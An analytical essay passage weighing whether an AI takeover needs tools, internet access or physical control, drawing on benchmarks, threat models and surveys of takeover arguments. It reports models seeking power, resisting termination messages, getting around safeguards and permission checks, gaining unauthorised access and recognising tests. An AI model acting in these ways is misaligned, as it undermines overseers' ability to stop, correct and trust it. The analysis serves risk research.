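Because most of these enhancements are cheap, many people besides the original developer can add them. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of capability thought to be dangerous. This seems especially sensible for tools and network access, because someone who tests a model in a chat window learns little about what it could do after a customer connects it to a company's computers.

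### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In both set-ups, Astra could play the game but had no internet access or software tools, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the value of tools.

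The set-ups differed in how they managed the model's context, the text it sees when it chooses a move. In the standard set-up, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other set-up preserved Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to fit. On the games Astra solved in both set-ups with the same reasoning setting, it also took less than a third of the time and used about half as much text in the second set-up.

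The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "high" in both set-ups, Astra scored 54.8 per cent in the standard one and 99.9 per cent in the one that preserved its context, a larger difference than between the headline scores. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the set-up that preserved its context.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official set-up, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest messages. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised long conversations, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their published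 scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

News coverage often missed the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes widespread comparisons of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard set-up. The fairer comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent. That improvement is still very large, and it has nothing to do with access.

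ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third set-up that did give it an extra tool, a closed workspace where it could run code. Astra wrote programs for individual games, including one that found routes through a maze. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Memory might count as an affordance in the broad sense of a resource that a system can use. It gives the system no new way to affect anything outside the game, but it can change what the system can do with the channels it already has. The operators of the locked room could make their model far more capable by changing how the server stores its conversations, without connecting any cables. An inspector who checked only the network connections would not detect the change.

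### Operating a computer through its screen

A model with an email tool can send email because a developer has written a program that connects the model to an email service. Developers have to connect it to a calendar and a bank account separately. Computer use replaces these separate connections with a general one. A program shows the model a picture of the screen, carries out the clicks and typing the model specifies, and sends a new picture, repeating these steps until the model stops.

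An AI agent that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard can use anything that a person can operate with them. For example, a furniture shop's supplier may take orders only through a website, and the shop may keep its accounts in a fifteen-year-old program that can't exchange data with other software. The agent can use both without any changes to them, because they already work for people.

Listing everything such a system can reach is therefore much harder. An engineer can write down ten software tools, but a browser leads to every site the agent can open and every account it can log in to. Permissions also become looser unless someone carefully limits them. Connections built for software are often restricted, for example to reading data without changing it, whereas an employee's login usually allows everything the employee may do.

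*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measures how well models do this kind of work. It has 108 long tasks, most of which require the model to take information from one application or online service and use it in another. In Anthropic's tests, the models operated a live computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and could take up to 500 steps per task. Each task has several checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of the credit a model earns, and the strict score is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint.

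| Model | Partial score (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 39.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9 | 36.1 |

These figures are for a corrected version of the tasks from August 2026. They may slightly understate the abilities of the two Fable models, which scored zero on any task where their safeguards intervened.

The gap between the columns is large because one mistake is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent has to order chairs for the furniture shop, and the task has four equally weighted checkpoints for the supplier, chair, quantity and address. If the agent gets only the address wrong, the chairs don't reach the shop, and the agent gets a partial score of 75 per cent and a strict score of zero.

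For a plan in which each task depends on the last, the strict score is more relevant. At 41.7 per cent per task, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row about 1.3 per cent of the time, if its failures were independent. Retrying after a failure may not help much. On Toolathlon, a test of 108 tasks with more than 600 software tools, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8 per cent of single attempts. If its failures had been random, it would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on almost 99 per cent of the tasks. The actual figure was 81.5 per cent, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

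OSWorld 2.0 has no version without computer access, because a model would score zero on every task. A model with full access but little capability would also score close to zero. Tools add to what a model can already do when it answers questions, but operating a computer requires both capability and access, so the score is more like a product of the two than a sum.

### Self-replication

Access matters for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The model needs somewhere to put the copy and a connection fast enough to transfer its parameters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models' success rates on tasks requiring the skills needed for self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

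This comparison between models shows growing capability, but it doesn't measure the effect of access. The Institute also cautions that success in its tests doesn't mean that a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions. To do that, a model would need all of the skills together. If there were four, and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each, it would succeed at all four only about 13 per cent of the time. Outside a test, a company that rents out computers may also ask who is paying, or shut down an account with unusual activity.

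A model in the locked room could pass every one of these tests and still have nowhere to copy itself. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, its absolute capability has grown but its contextual capability hasn't. But an operator now risks more by granting the same access. Connecting a model to a cloud computing account was a fairly small risk when models failed almost all of these tasks, and it is a larger one now.

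### What models do with the access they have

A system's propensity to misuse its access is harder to measure than its skill. In tests with live internet access and safeguards switched off, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). That rate applies to models without some of the protections that customers would normally have. Measuring how much the internet connection contributed would require running the same tasks offline too.

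In a larger study, *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of an isolated Linux machine and gave them ordinary maintenance work. They looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. They chose tasks in which power-seeking would be useful but never necessary.

Each model did ten runs of ten consecutive tasks in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. In one condition, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it failed too many tests. In another, they warned that somebody would review its work for shortcuts. The third condition combined the threat and the warning, and the fourth had neither.

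An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, because the model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started them without being asked. The conditions made little difference to the rate. Before the correction, the judge flagged 2.0 per cent of tasks in the plain condition and 1.0 per cent under the threat of termination.

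Incidents were more common in longer tasks. The rate was 8.7 per cent when a model took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent when it took five or fewer. This pattern wasn't significant for every model, but it might matter for agents that work for days. Even at a rate of 1.4 per cent per task, an agent that did 100 tasks would have about a 76 per cent chance of at least one incident, if incidents were independent. Most would presumably be minor.

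The true rate could be higher than 1.4 per cent, because the reviewers checked every case the judge had flagged but only a sample of the 2,749 it had passed. They found no mistakes in the first 51 they sampled, but that result alone would be compatible with the judge missing up to about 157 cases, using a standard 95 per cent limit. They then checked more and again found none, which lowers the limit, but they don't report how many they checked. The judge also passed some unnecessary use of administrator rights when it was standard practice.

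The headline figures also leave out a separate measure, on which GPT-5.2 refused a genuine instruction to abandon its task in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 60 to 70 per cent. Both models explained that they doubted the message was authentic. Some suspicion is useful, because an agent that obeyed every message claiming authority would be easy to hijack. But these rates are worrying for operators who rely on messages to stop an agent.

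Evidence from actual use is reassuring but limited. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company, it found attempts to get around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of outputs. This figure isn't comparable with the Institute's 8 per cent, because a single run can contain many outputs. The attempts were apparently meant to finish the user's task, as was the unauthorised access that OpenAI's agents gained at Hugging Face in July 2026.

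A further weakness of all the tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. Azarm and colleagues made their environment realistic and searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. As with Alex in Cotra's story, good behaviour on an isolated machine is weak evidence of what a system would do with much wider access.

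### From task scores to the risk of takeover

To find out how much access adds to the risk of takeover, one would have to compare the same system with and without it:

added risk = P(takeover | access) − P(takeover | no access).

Each of these probabilities is the chance that the system attempts a takeover multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Studies such as SysAdmin provide some evidence about the chance of an attempt, but the acts they observe are much smaller than a takeover. Task scores are relevant to the chance of success, but the people who set those tasks want them done and don't try to stop the model. In a takeover, people would change passwords, disconnect machines and call for help.

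A task score is also an average, while a plan can fail at its weakest step. Suppose a takeover required three steps, with a 40 per cent chance of success at the first, 90 per cent at the second and 0.1 per cent at the third. The whole plan would have a 0.036 per cent chance. A tool that doubled the system's chance at the first step, much as tools doubled Fable 5.1's score at reading charts, would raise this to 0.072 per cent. Suppose instead that the third step is impossible offline but has an even chance with a network connection. The connection would raise the plan's chance from zero to 18 per cent, even if it didn't improve the system's score on any exam. We can't tell how much a given gain on a test matters without knowing which steps are hard.

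A more useful experiment than any of these would vary the access itself. Azarm and colleagues changed the instructions but gave every model the same control of the same kind of machine. Researchers could give one model the same tasks with no network, with read-only web access and with a full set of accounts, then count the tasks it completed and the unauthorised actions it took. If unauthorised actions rose much faster than completed tasks, operators would have good reason to grant less access. Such an experiment still couldn't measure the chance of a successful takeover, because researchers can run it safely only where a takeover is impossible.

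## Is online access enough without control of physical things?

An AI agent with a network connection and a bank account still depends on people to make its chips, maintain the building that houses them, and repair the electrical grid. It could have all the digital access a person has and still be unable to move physical objects. Whether it could take power from humanity depends on what else a takeover requires, and whether it could get those things with money and messages. Keeping power is probably harder than seizing it, because the system would need working power stations immediately and new chips within a few years.

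### Remote workers in very large numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI's lack of a body matters much. They argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* that an AI with internet access can do anything "a remote human worker or hacker could do from their computer". That covers a lot, because much physical work begins with somebody typing, as when the owner of a furniture shop orders 500 chairs online.

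She can do this because the supplier, the haulier and the bank cooperate. They would probably stop if the police told them the buyer was an AI system trying to overthrow the government, and the bank could freeze the system's account. Online access gives an AI system real economic power, but only while other people cooperate with it.

Holden Karnofsky argues that sheer numbers could make up for this weakness. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside why AI systems might turn on people and asks who would win if they did. He assumes that they coordinate with each other, and that each can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely. He then estimates how many there would be:

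1. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Using a forecasting report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy.
2. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run it for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds in total, or about 300 million years.
3. Its owner could spend this on several hundred million copies for a year each, equivalent to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.
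4. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might reach billions.

Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about those people, so we should worry about the AIs too.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. Many current models reason at length before they answer, which takes more computation. If a copy needed 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be about 3 million copies instead of 300 million. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei also describes millions of copies, running on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027, but each works at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million of them would do as much work as 10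 to 100 million people, so his figure is closer to Karnofsky's than it looks.

But both figures measure an amount of thinking, and Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may hold the copies back. The copies would also run on servers that people can switch off, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for them. In his scenario they need a "headquarters", where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might be its legal owners, or a government might agree to protect it. So even on Karnofsky's account, the AI systems start with online access but end up controlling land, buildings and machines.

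### Raising an army

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, doubts Karnofsky's claim that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he grants the AI a trillion dollars and a virtual workforce of a million, then asks what it would do next.

Lee argues that an AI would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory was for. The AI would also have to recruit skilled workers, who would notice what they were building, and some of them would tell the government. On a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and a sudden stream of deliveries would attract attention. Lee concedes that a superintelligent system might think of something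 he can't, but he still expects people to notice and stop any private army long before it could threaten the world.

Karnofsky's scenario offers a reply to this objection: the AI systems may not have to build an army. If armed forces already use AI to operate large numbers of drones and other equipment, people have already supplied the factories, permits and recruits, thinking they were strengthening their own side. This reply works only if governments give AI systems that much control. Lee thinks they should refuse, and that keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure is a better response to the risk than trying to prevent hostile AI. One of his readers objected that this policy would be very expensive because it would also hold back useful AI and robots throughout the physical economy.

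Lee and Karnofsky therefore disagree less than they seem to. Lee's argument is strong against the possibility of takeover by an AI system that starts with only money, but it has little bearing on one that people have already put in charge of physical equipment.

### Infrastructure that people hand over

*Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligent system wouldn't have to seize the power grid, the financial system or the internet, because people would already have put AI in charge of them. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but the essay gives only its author's view.

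The argument is that an AI system able to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy. It would almost by definition be the most capable system available, and people generally give work to the best system they can afford and replace it when a better one appears. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind to control the cooling of its servers, and cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. People soon come to expect savings like this.

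Competition is likely to weaken human supervision, according to both the essay and Kulveit and colleagues. Once AI trades more profitably than people do, an investment firm that follows its AI blindly will make far more money than one that studies every recommendation first, because the first firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

People could still switch the system off, but *Takeover Not Required* argues that they wouldn't agree to do so in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics complained that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. An AI shutdown would last longer, and rival countries would have to agree to it. It would also get harder with each improvement in AI.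 If AI helps a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing it means letting 100 more people die every week, even though nobody blamed the hospital for those deaths before it had AI.

The Edison case shows how much people dislike losing power for a minute, but nobody in 1931 thought that leaving the lights on was dangerous. In early 2020, governments did see a danger, and many closed large parts of their economies within weeks, but that danger was already visible in hospitals. The essay's more worrying prediction is that experts would still be arguing about whether an AI system was dangerous when it was time to act.

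Running a power grid also differs from repairing one. An AI system can balance supply and demand from a data centre, but people have to fix the lines after a storm. When Lee first wrote about the subject, he noted that few if any robots could mend overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The AI system would therefore depend on people, just as they would depend on it. Repair crews could in principle defeat a hostile AI system by refusing to work, even if nobody found an off switch. But they would lose their own electricity too, so they would face much the same problem the essay describes, of agreeing to act and accepting the losses.

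### Know-how and experiments

Some of what an AI system would need can't be found or bought online. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee discuss a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine, and much of this knowledge has never been written down.

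Cotra gives two replies. The first is that companies will want to automate this work because it is profitable, so they may have trained AI systems to do it by the time it matters. The second is that more capable systems might teach themselves by reading the textbooks and improving at the job through trial and error. The first reply is more convincing for chip factories than for the rest of the supply chain. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that chips depend on mines, shipping and thousands of components, and companies may have much less reason to automate some of these. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work that companies haven't specifically automated.

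Her second reply seems right in the long run, but trial and error takes time. Let D be the time a project spends on design, s the factor by which AI speeds up the design work, n the number of rounds of building and testing, and t the length of each round. The project then takes

D/s + n × t.

Suppose a new engine needs six years of design and four rounds of tests that last a year each, which makes ten years in all. An AI system that designs 100 times faster reduces the total to about 4.06 years. One that designs 1,000 times faster saves less than three weeks more.

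Lee made this point about rockets in another discussion on Understanding AI. A million fast AI systems could design one quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader replied that AI could also reduce the number of tests by using better simulations and records of past experiments. Engineers already design skyscrapers without building a series of failed ones first. In the engine example, going from four rounds of tests to one would cut the total time from 4.06 years to 1.06.

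Lee answered that every simulation simplifies the world, and only a physical test can confirm that the simplifications are harmless. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification. The reader seems to be right about things that resemble what people have built many times before, and Lee about new kinds of things. If so, a takeover that relied on existing machines would face much less delay than one that needed a new kind of weapon.

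A system could also make up for its lack of physical experience by directing people to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Among those who could use a language model, 5.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded in the language model group and five in the internet-only group.

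More than nine in ten people failed with either kind of help, so for these beginners advice was a poor substitute for practical experience. The comparison between the groups is much less certain, because so few people succeeded. A rough 95 per cent interval for the language model's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, and a rise of 6 points would almost double the rate.

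The trial used language models from mid-2025, so we can't infer from it how much later ones would help. A model that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened might be far more useful than one that answers questions. The trial also tested novices, so it is weak evidence about an AI system with money, which could hire experienced technicians. The system would still have to find technicians who were willing to do the work or didn't understand what it was for.

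### Robots in 2026

With robots, an AI wouldn't need to find people to do physical work for it. According to Cotra, companies now produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful yet. She suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and point to recent progress from training robot controllers at high speed in simulation. If they are right, a much better AI system could make existing robots useful almost immediately, and the later such a system arrives, the more robots there will be for it to use.

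Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and human hands have many touch sensors to help with this. Collier mentioned the common reply that robots could combine other kinds of sensor, much as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras. Lee concedes that a cheap, reliable robot with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, perhaps if people gave some machines bigger knobs.

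He is more worried about how long robots last. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. The sooner robots fail, the more of them factories have to make or repair each year to keep the same number working. To keep a million robots working, factories would have to replace 100,000 a year if each lasted ten years, or make 52 million repairs a year if each broke down every week.

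Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate a clear trend in production, as people do for solar panels. If companies made 10,000 good humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Lee agreed that manufacturing grows fairly predictably once it has started, but not that reliability improves predictably. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Six years ago, Lee visited a company whose small delivery robots already worked well on pavements. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

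Lee expects machines simpler than humanoid robots to do most tasks. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it needs a person only to bring it a box of parts. Machines might then do 95 or 99 per cent of the work while people remained essential for the rest.

### How many people would AI need?

Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if AI systems and the machines they control could maintain themselves, and keep growing in number, even if every human died. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree partly because Cotra takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent systems could invent tiny self-replicating machines and so not need humanoid robots. Lee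 thinks this might well require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

AI systems could take over without being self-sufficient if enough people kept working. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She can imagine a future in which millions of robots do most of the work and only thousands of people are still needed. Lee thinks the number would stay much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered. If the AI systems need a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when a machine gets stuck.

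The number of workers matters because a takeover would depend on their obedience. Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries would be very hard to coerce, and they could do enormous damage by refusing to work. A few thousand might be bribed, threatened or won over. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* similarly argues that capable robots would remove an obstacle to attacks, because the most dangerous physical actions today need several people to cooperate.

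The workers may not see themselves as obeying an AI system. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage of rapid industrial growth in which AI directs human labourers, followed by fully automated robot factories and eventually nanotechnology. It estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Lee accepts that an AI system could in principle run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. They might accept a milder version that paid well, and warehouse workers already collect whatever items a computer assigns them.

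### What people would lose

How much physical control a takeover needs also depends on what it does to people. Bales distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, which is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But someone can gain power to do things without leaving anyone worse off, as when a researcher gets rich by curing a disease. So it doesn't immediately follow that powerful AI systems would leave humans powerless, and Bales describes three ways they might.

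He doesn't say what access each of them would require, so the last column of this table is an inference from his examples.

| Form | What happens to people | What AI systems would need |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems exercise illegitimate power over them | Means of paying, threatening or directing people, which could be entirely digital |
| Incapacitation | They lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter | Control of physical resources on a very large scale, or of the people who manage them |
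| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation | Control of the most important decisions, and people or machines to carry them out |

Not all power over people is domination. A basketball coach tells the players what to do, but they have agreed to this and it is for their benefit. An AI system that hired people for its own purposes is a harder case, and Bales mentions a view on which this wouldn't be domination if the workers benefited. Domination fits a purely online system best, because it uses human labour and so doesn't require robots.

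It also requires AI systems that are capable enough to control people but could still gain from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Bales calls this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. The discussion of robots suggests that it does, at least for a while, since an AI system could become very good at planning and persuasion years before it could do without human repair crews. But a system that needs people has reasons to treat them well. Bales points out that war brings losses and risks even for the winner, and that trade may be a better way to get someone's labour. People might also use other AI systems to fight back.

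Incapacitation usually takes more physical power, because someone has to occupy the land, take the materials or keep people away from them. An AI system could do some of this through companies and officials who obeyed it, but these people would also need food and shelter, and might rebel. Bales thinks incapacitation is most plausible if AI systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales and are always easier to achieve with more resources. For example, a stock-trading system might want to make as much money as possible forever. A system that only wants to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute would have little reason to seize land or materials, because its goal is too narrow.

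Human extinction would require the most physical independence. Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and keep running, since otherwise the power stations would soon fail. A system that wasn't trying to survive wouldn't need self-sufficiency, but it wouldn't hold power afterwards either. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so some may adapt even to an extreme disaster. They ask for separate evidence for each step between an AI failure and extinction, and warn against treating excellent performance on an intellectual task as evidence for the whole sequence.

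Humanity could become disenfranchised with very little force, for example by gradually handing over decisions to AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. But while people still ran the mines and power stations, they could try to take those decisions back by refusing to work. At the other extreme, Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have good lives but almost no say in what happened beyond Earth, and the AI systems would need more physical power than anyone has ever had.

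Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. The case for expecting them is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than people, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

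## Can it be assumed that capable AI systems will have access?

Many people who argue that AI could take over spend little time on how a system would get tools and internet access, because they expect companies to provide both. An agent that can order 500 chairs is worth more to a furniture shop than a chatbot that can only recommend them, so somebody will connect the agent to the supplier's website. If they are right, it may not matter much whether a takeover requires direct access to tools and the internet, since people will already have provided it.

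The assumption that capable AI systems will have access is a forecast about human decisions. Whether an argument can rely on it depends on how close to certain it is and on the argument's purpose.

### Leaving out a number close to one

Take an estimate that multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(takeover) = P(C) × P(X | C) × P(T | C, X) × P(S | C, X, T).

C means that somebody builds a capable enough system, X that the system has wide access, T that it tries to take over, and S that it succeeds. The numbers in this example are invented. If the terms for C, T and S are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, they multiply to 0.02. If the access term is 0.95, the probability of a takeover is 1.9 per cent, and leaving access out gives 2 per cent. That difference does not matter, because nobody can estimate the other terms nearly that accurately. If the access term is 0.5, the probability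 is 1 per cent, and leaving access out doubles it.

Multiplying the chance of access by the chance of takeover with access exaggerates the effect of access if a system can sometimes take over without it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the chance of takeover is 4 per cent with network access and 1 per cent without. If the chance of access is 95 per cent, the overall chance of takeover is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 per cent. If the chance of access is 50 per cent, the overall chance is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 per cent, which is about a third lower. The simple product would fall by nearly half, from 3.8 to 2 per cent.

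The access term in the product is the chance that a system capable enough to be dangerous has access, which may be very different from the chance for AI systems in general. Suppose that, out of 100 systems, 50 have wide access and 20 are dangerously capable. If access had nothing to do with capability, we would expect 10 of the 20 dangerous systems to have wide access. But capable systems are more useful, which gives people more reason to connect them, so perhaps 18 of the 20 have it. Or perhaps companies are more careful with systems that worry them, and connect only 4.

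There is some evidence for both tendencies. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, reports that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. Departments also tended to shift towards frontier models faster when benchmark scores for their kind of work improved more, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.14 to 0.69, so the link could be strong or absent. The request counts also don't show whether the models were given access, and many requests may have come through an ordinary chat window.

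Greater capability can lead to tighter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes several changes that OpenAI made to its safety practices that summer, after the breach at Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that Astra, then unreleased, may have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

Access may also depend on how a system behaves. If a company connects only the models that do well in safety tests, and the tests work, then connected systems will be less likely than average to attempt a takeover. Someone who sets the access term at 0.95 because companies are careful about what they connect should therefore lower the term for T as well.

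### Ten developers

Even if each developer would probably keep its systems offline, one exception might be enough. Suppose ten developers decide independently, and each has a 30 per cent chance of granting wide access. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one grants access is about 97 per cent.

Developers' decisions about granting access are correlated, because they face many of the same laws, customers and news. Suppose there are ten developers, and conditions are equally likely to be permissive or strict. Each developer has a 55 per cent chance of granting access under permissive conditions and a 5 per cent chance under strict ones, so its overall chance is 30 per cent. At least one of the ten is almost certain to grant access under permissive conditions, but the chance is only 40 per cent under strict ones, which gives 70 per cent overall.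 If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of at least one granting access would be 30 per cent.

War could affect many organisations at once. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that fragile states might respond to a long conflict by using AI in place of people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. They call this plausible but dependent on context, and think the effect could reverse if AI assisted officials without replacing them. They multiply probabilities for two other risks, and warn that when pathways share a cause, an analyst may count it more than once. They give no numbers for loss of control because they think even rough ones would be falsely precise.

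Competition makes developers' decisions depend on one another in a different way. If a company that connects its model starts winning customers, its rivals may connect theirs too. This would barely change the chance that at least one developer grants access, which is already 97 per cent if developers decide independently, but it could raise the number of connected systems from an expected three to ten.

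The calculation also treats all ten developers alike. If only three have a system capable enough to be dangerous, the chance that at least one of those three grants access is 66 per cent. The calculation also assumes that each decision is final, but a developer that grants access can later withdraw it.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky (2012) thought people should expect advanced AI to have no power to act at all. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why he didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

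His example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore it. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to maximise anything. Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with the same first step and a different second one:

1. Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the available data.
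2. If the program is a tool, summarise the calculation for the user. If it is an agent, carry out the action.

A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose which version of the second to write. Karnofsky thought this was possible with most or all modern software, so a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. In his view, anyone who released a powerful system as an agent would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

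Commenters on the post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* saw difficulties with this. One pointed out that people who follow a big, complicated plan without understanding it could unknowingly help a system take over, even if the system only displayed directions. Another, a system administrator, said that once a program reliably answers a question, the next step is to let it act with as little human input as possible, because the administrator has other work to do. The question-answerer becomes a tool and then an agent. The administrator had needed long experience and many errors to learn how to do this without the programs making a mess, and the programs still produced surprises.

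### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern generalizes from this kind of habit. The first half of the argument is economic. The delay caused by human approval matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to reduce this delay.

Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of work and 10 minutes for someone to check the result. When people do the work, skipping the check saves a sixth of the time. If an AI system does the work 100 times faster, the work takes half a minute and the check still takes 10 minutes, so skipping the check makes the job 21 times faster. A manager who would never have dropped the check before might now find it hard to justify keeping it.

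The check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play with help from a program. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

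However, chess is an easy case for this argument because the program and the player share the goal of winning. A human who can't improve the moves has nothing else to contribute to the game. But if an AI system might be pursuing something its owner doesn't want, a person who asks what an action is for could still be useful long after the system has become better than that person at choosing actions.

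The second half of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An AI system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem, and what to look up. An agent can also act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But buyers care about more than performance, and a restriction that slightly reduces performance may be worth having if it prevents a rare disaster. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

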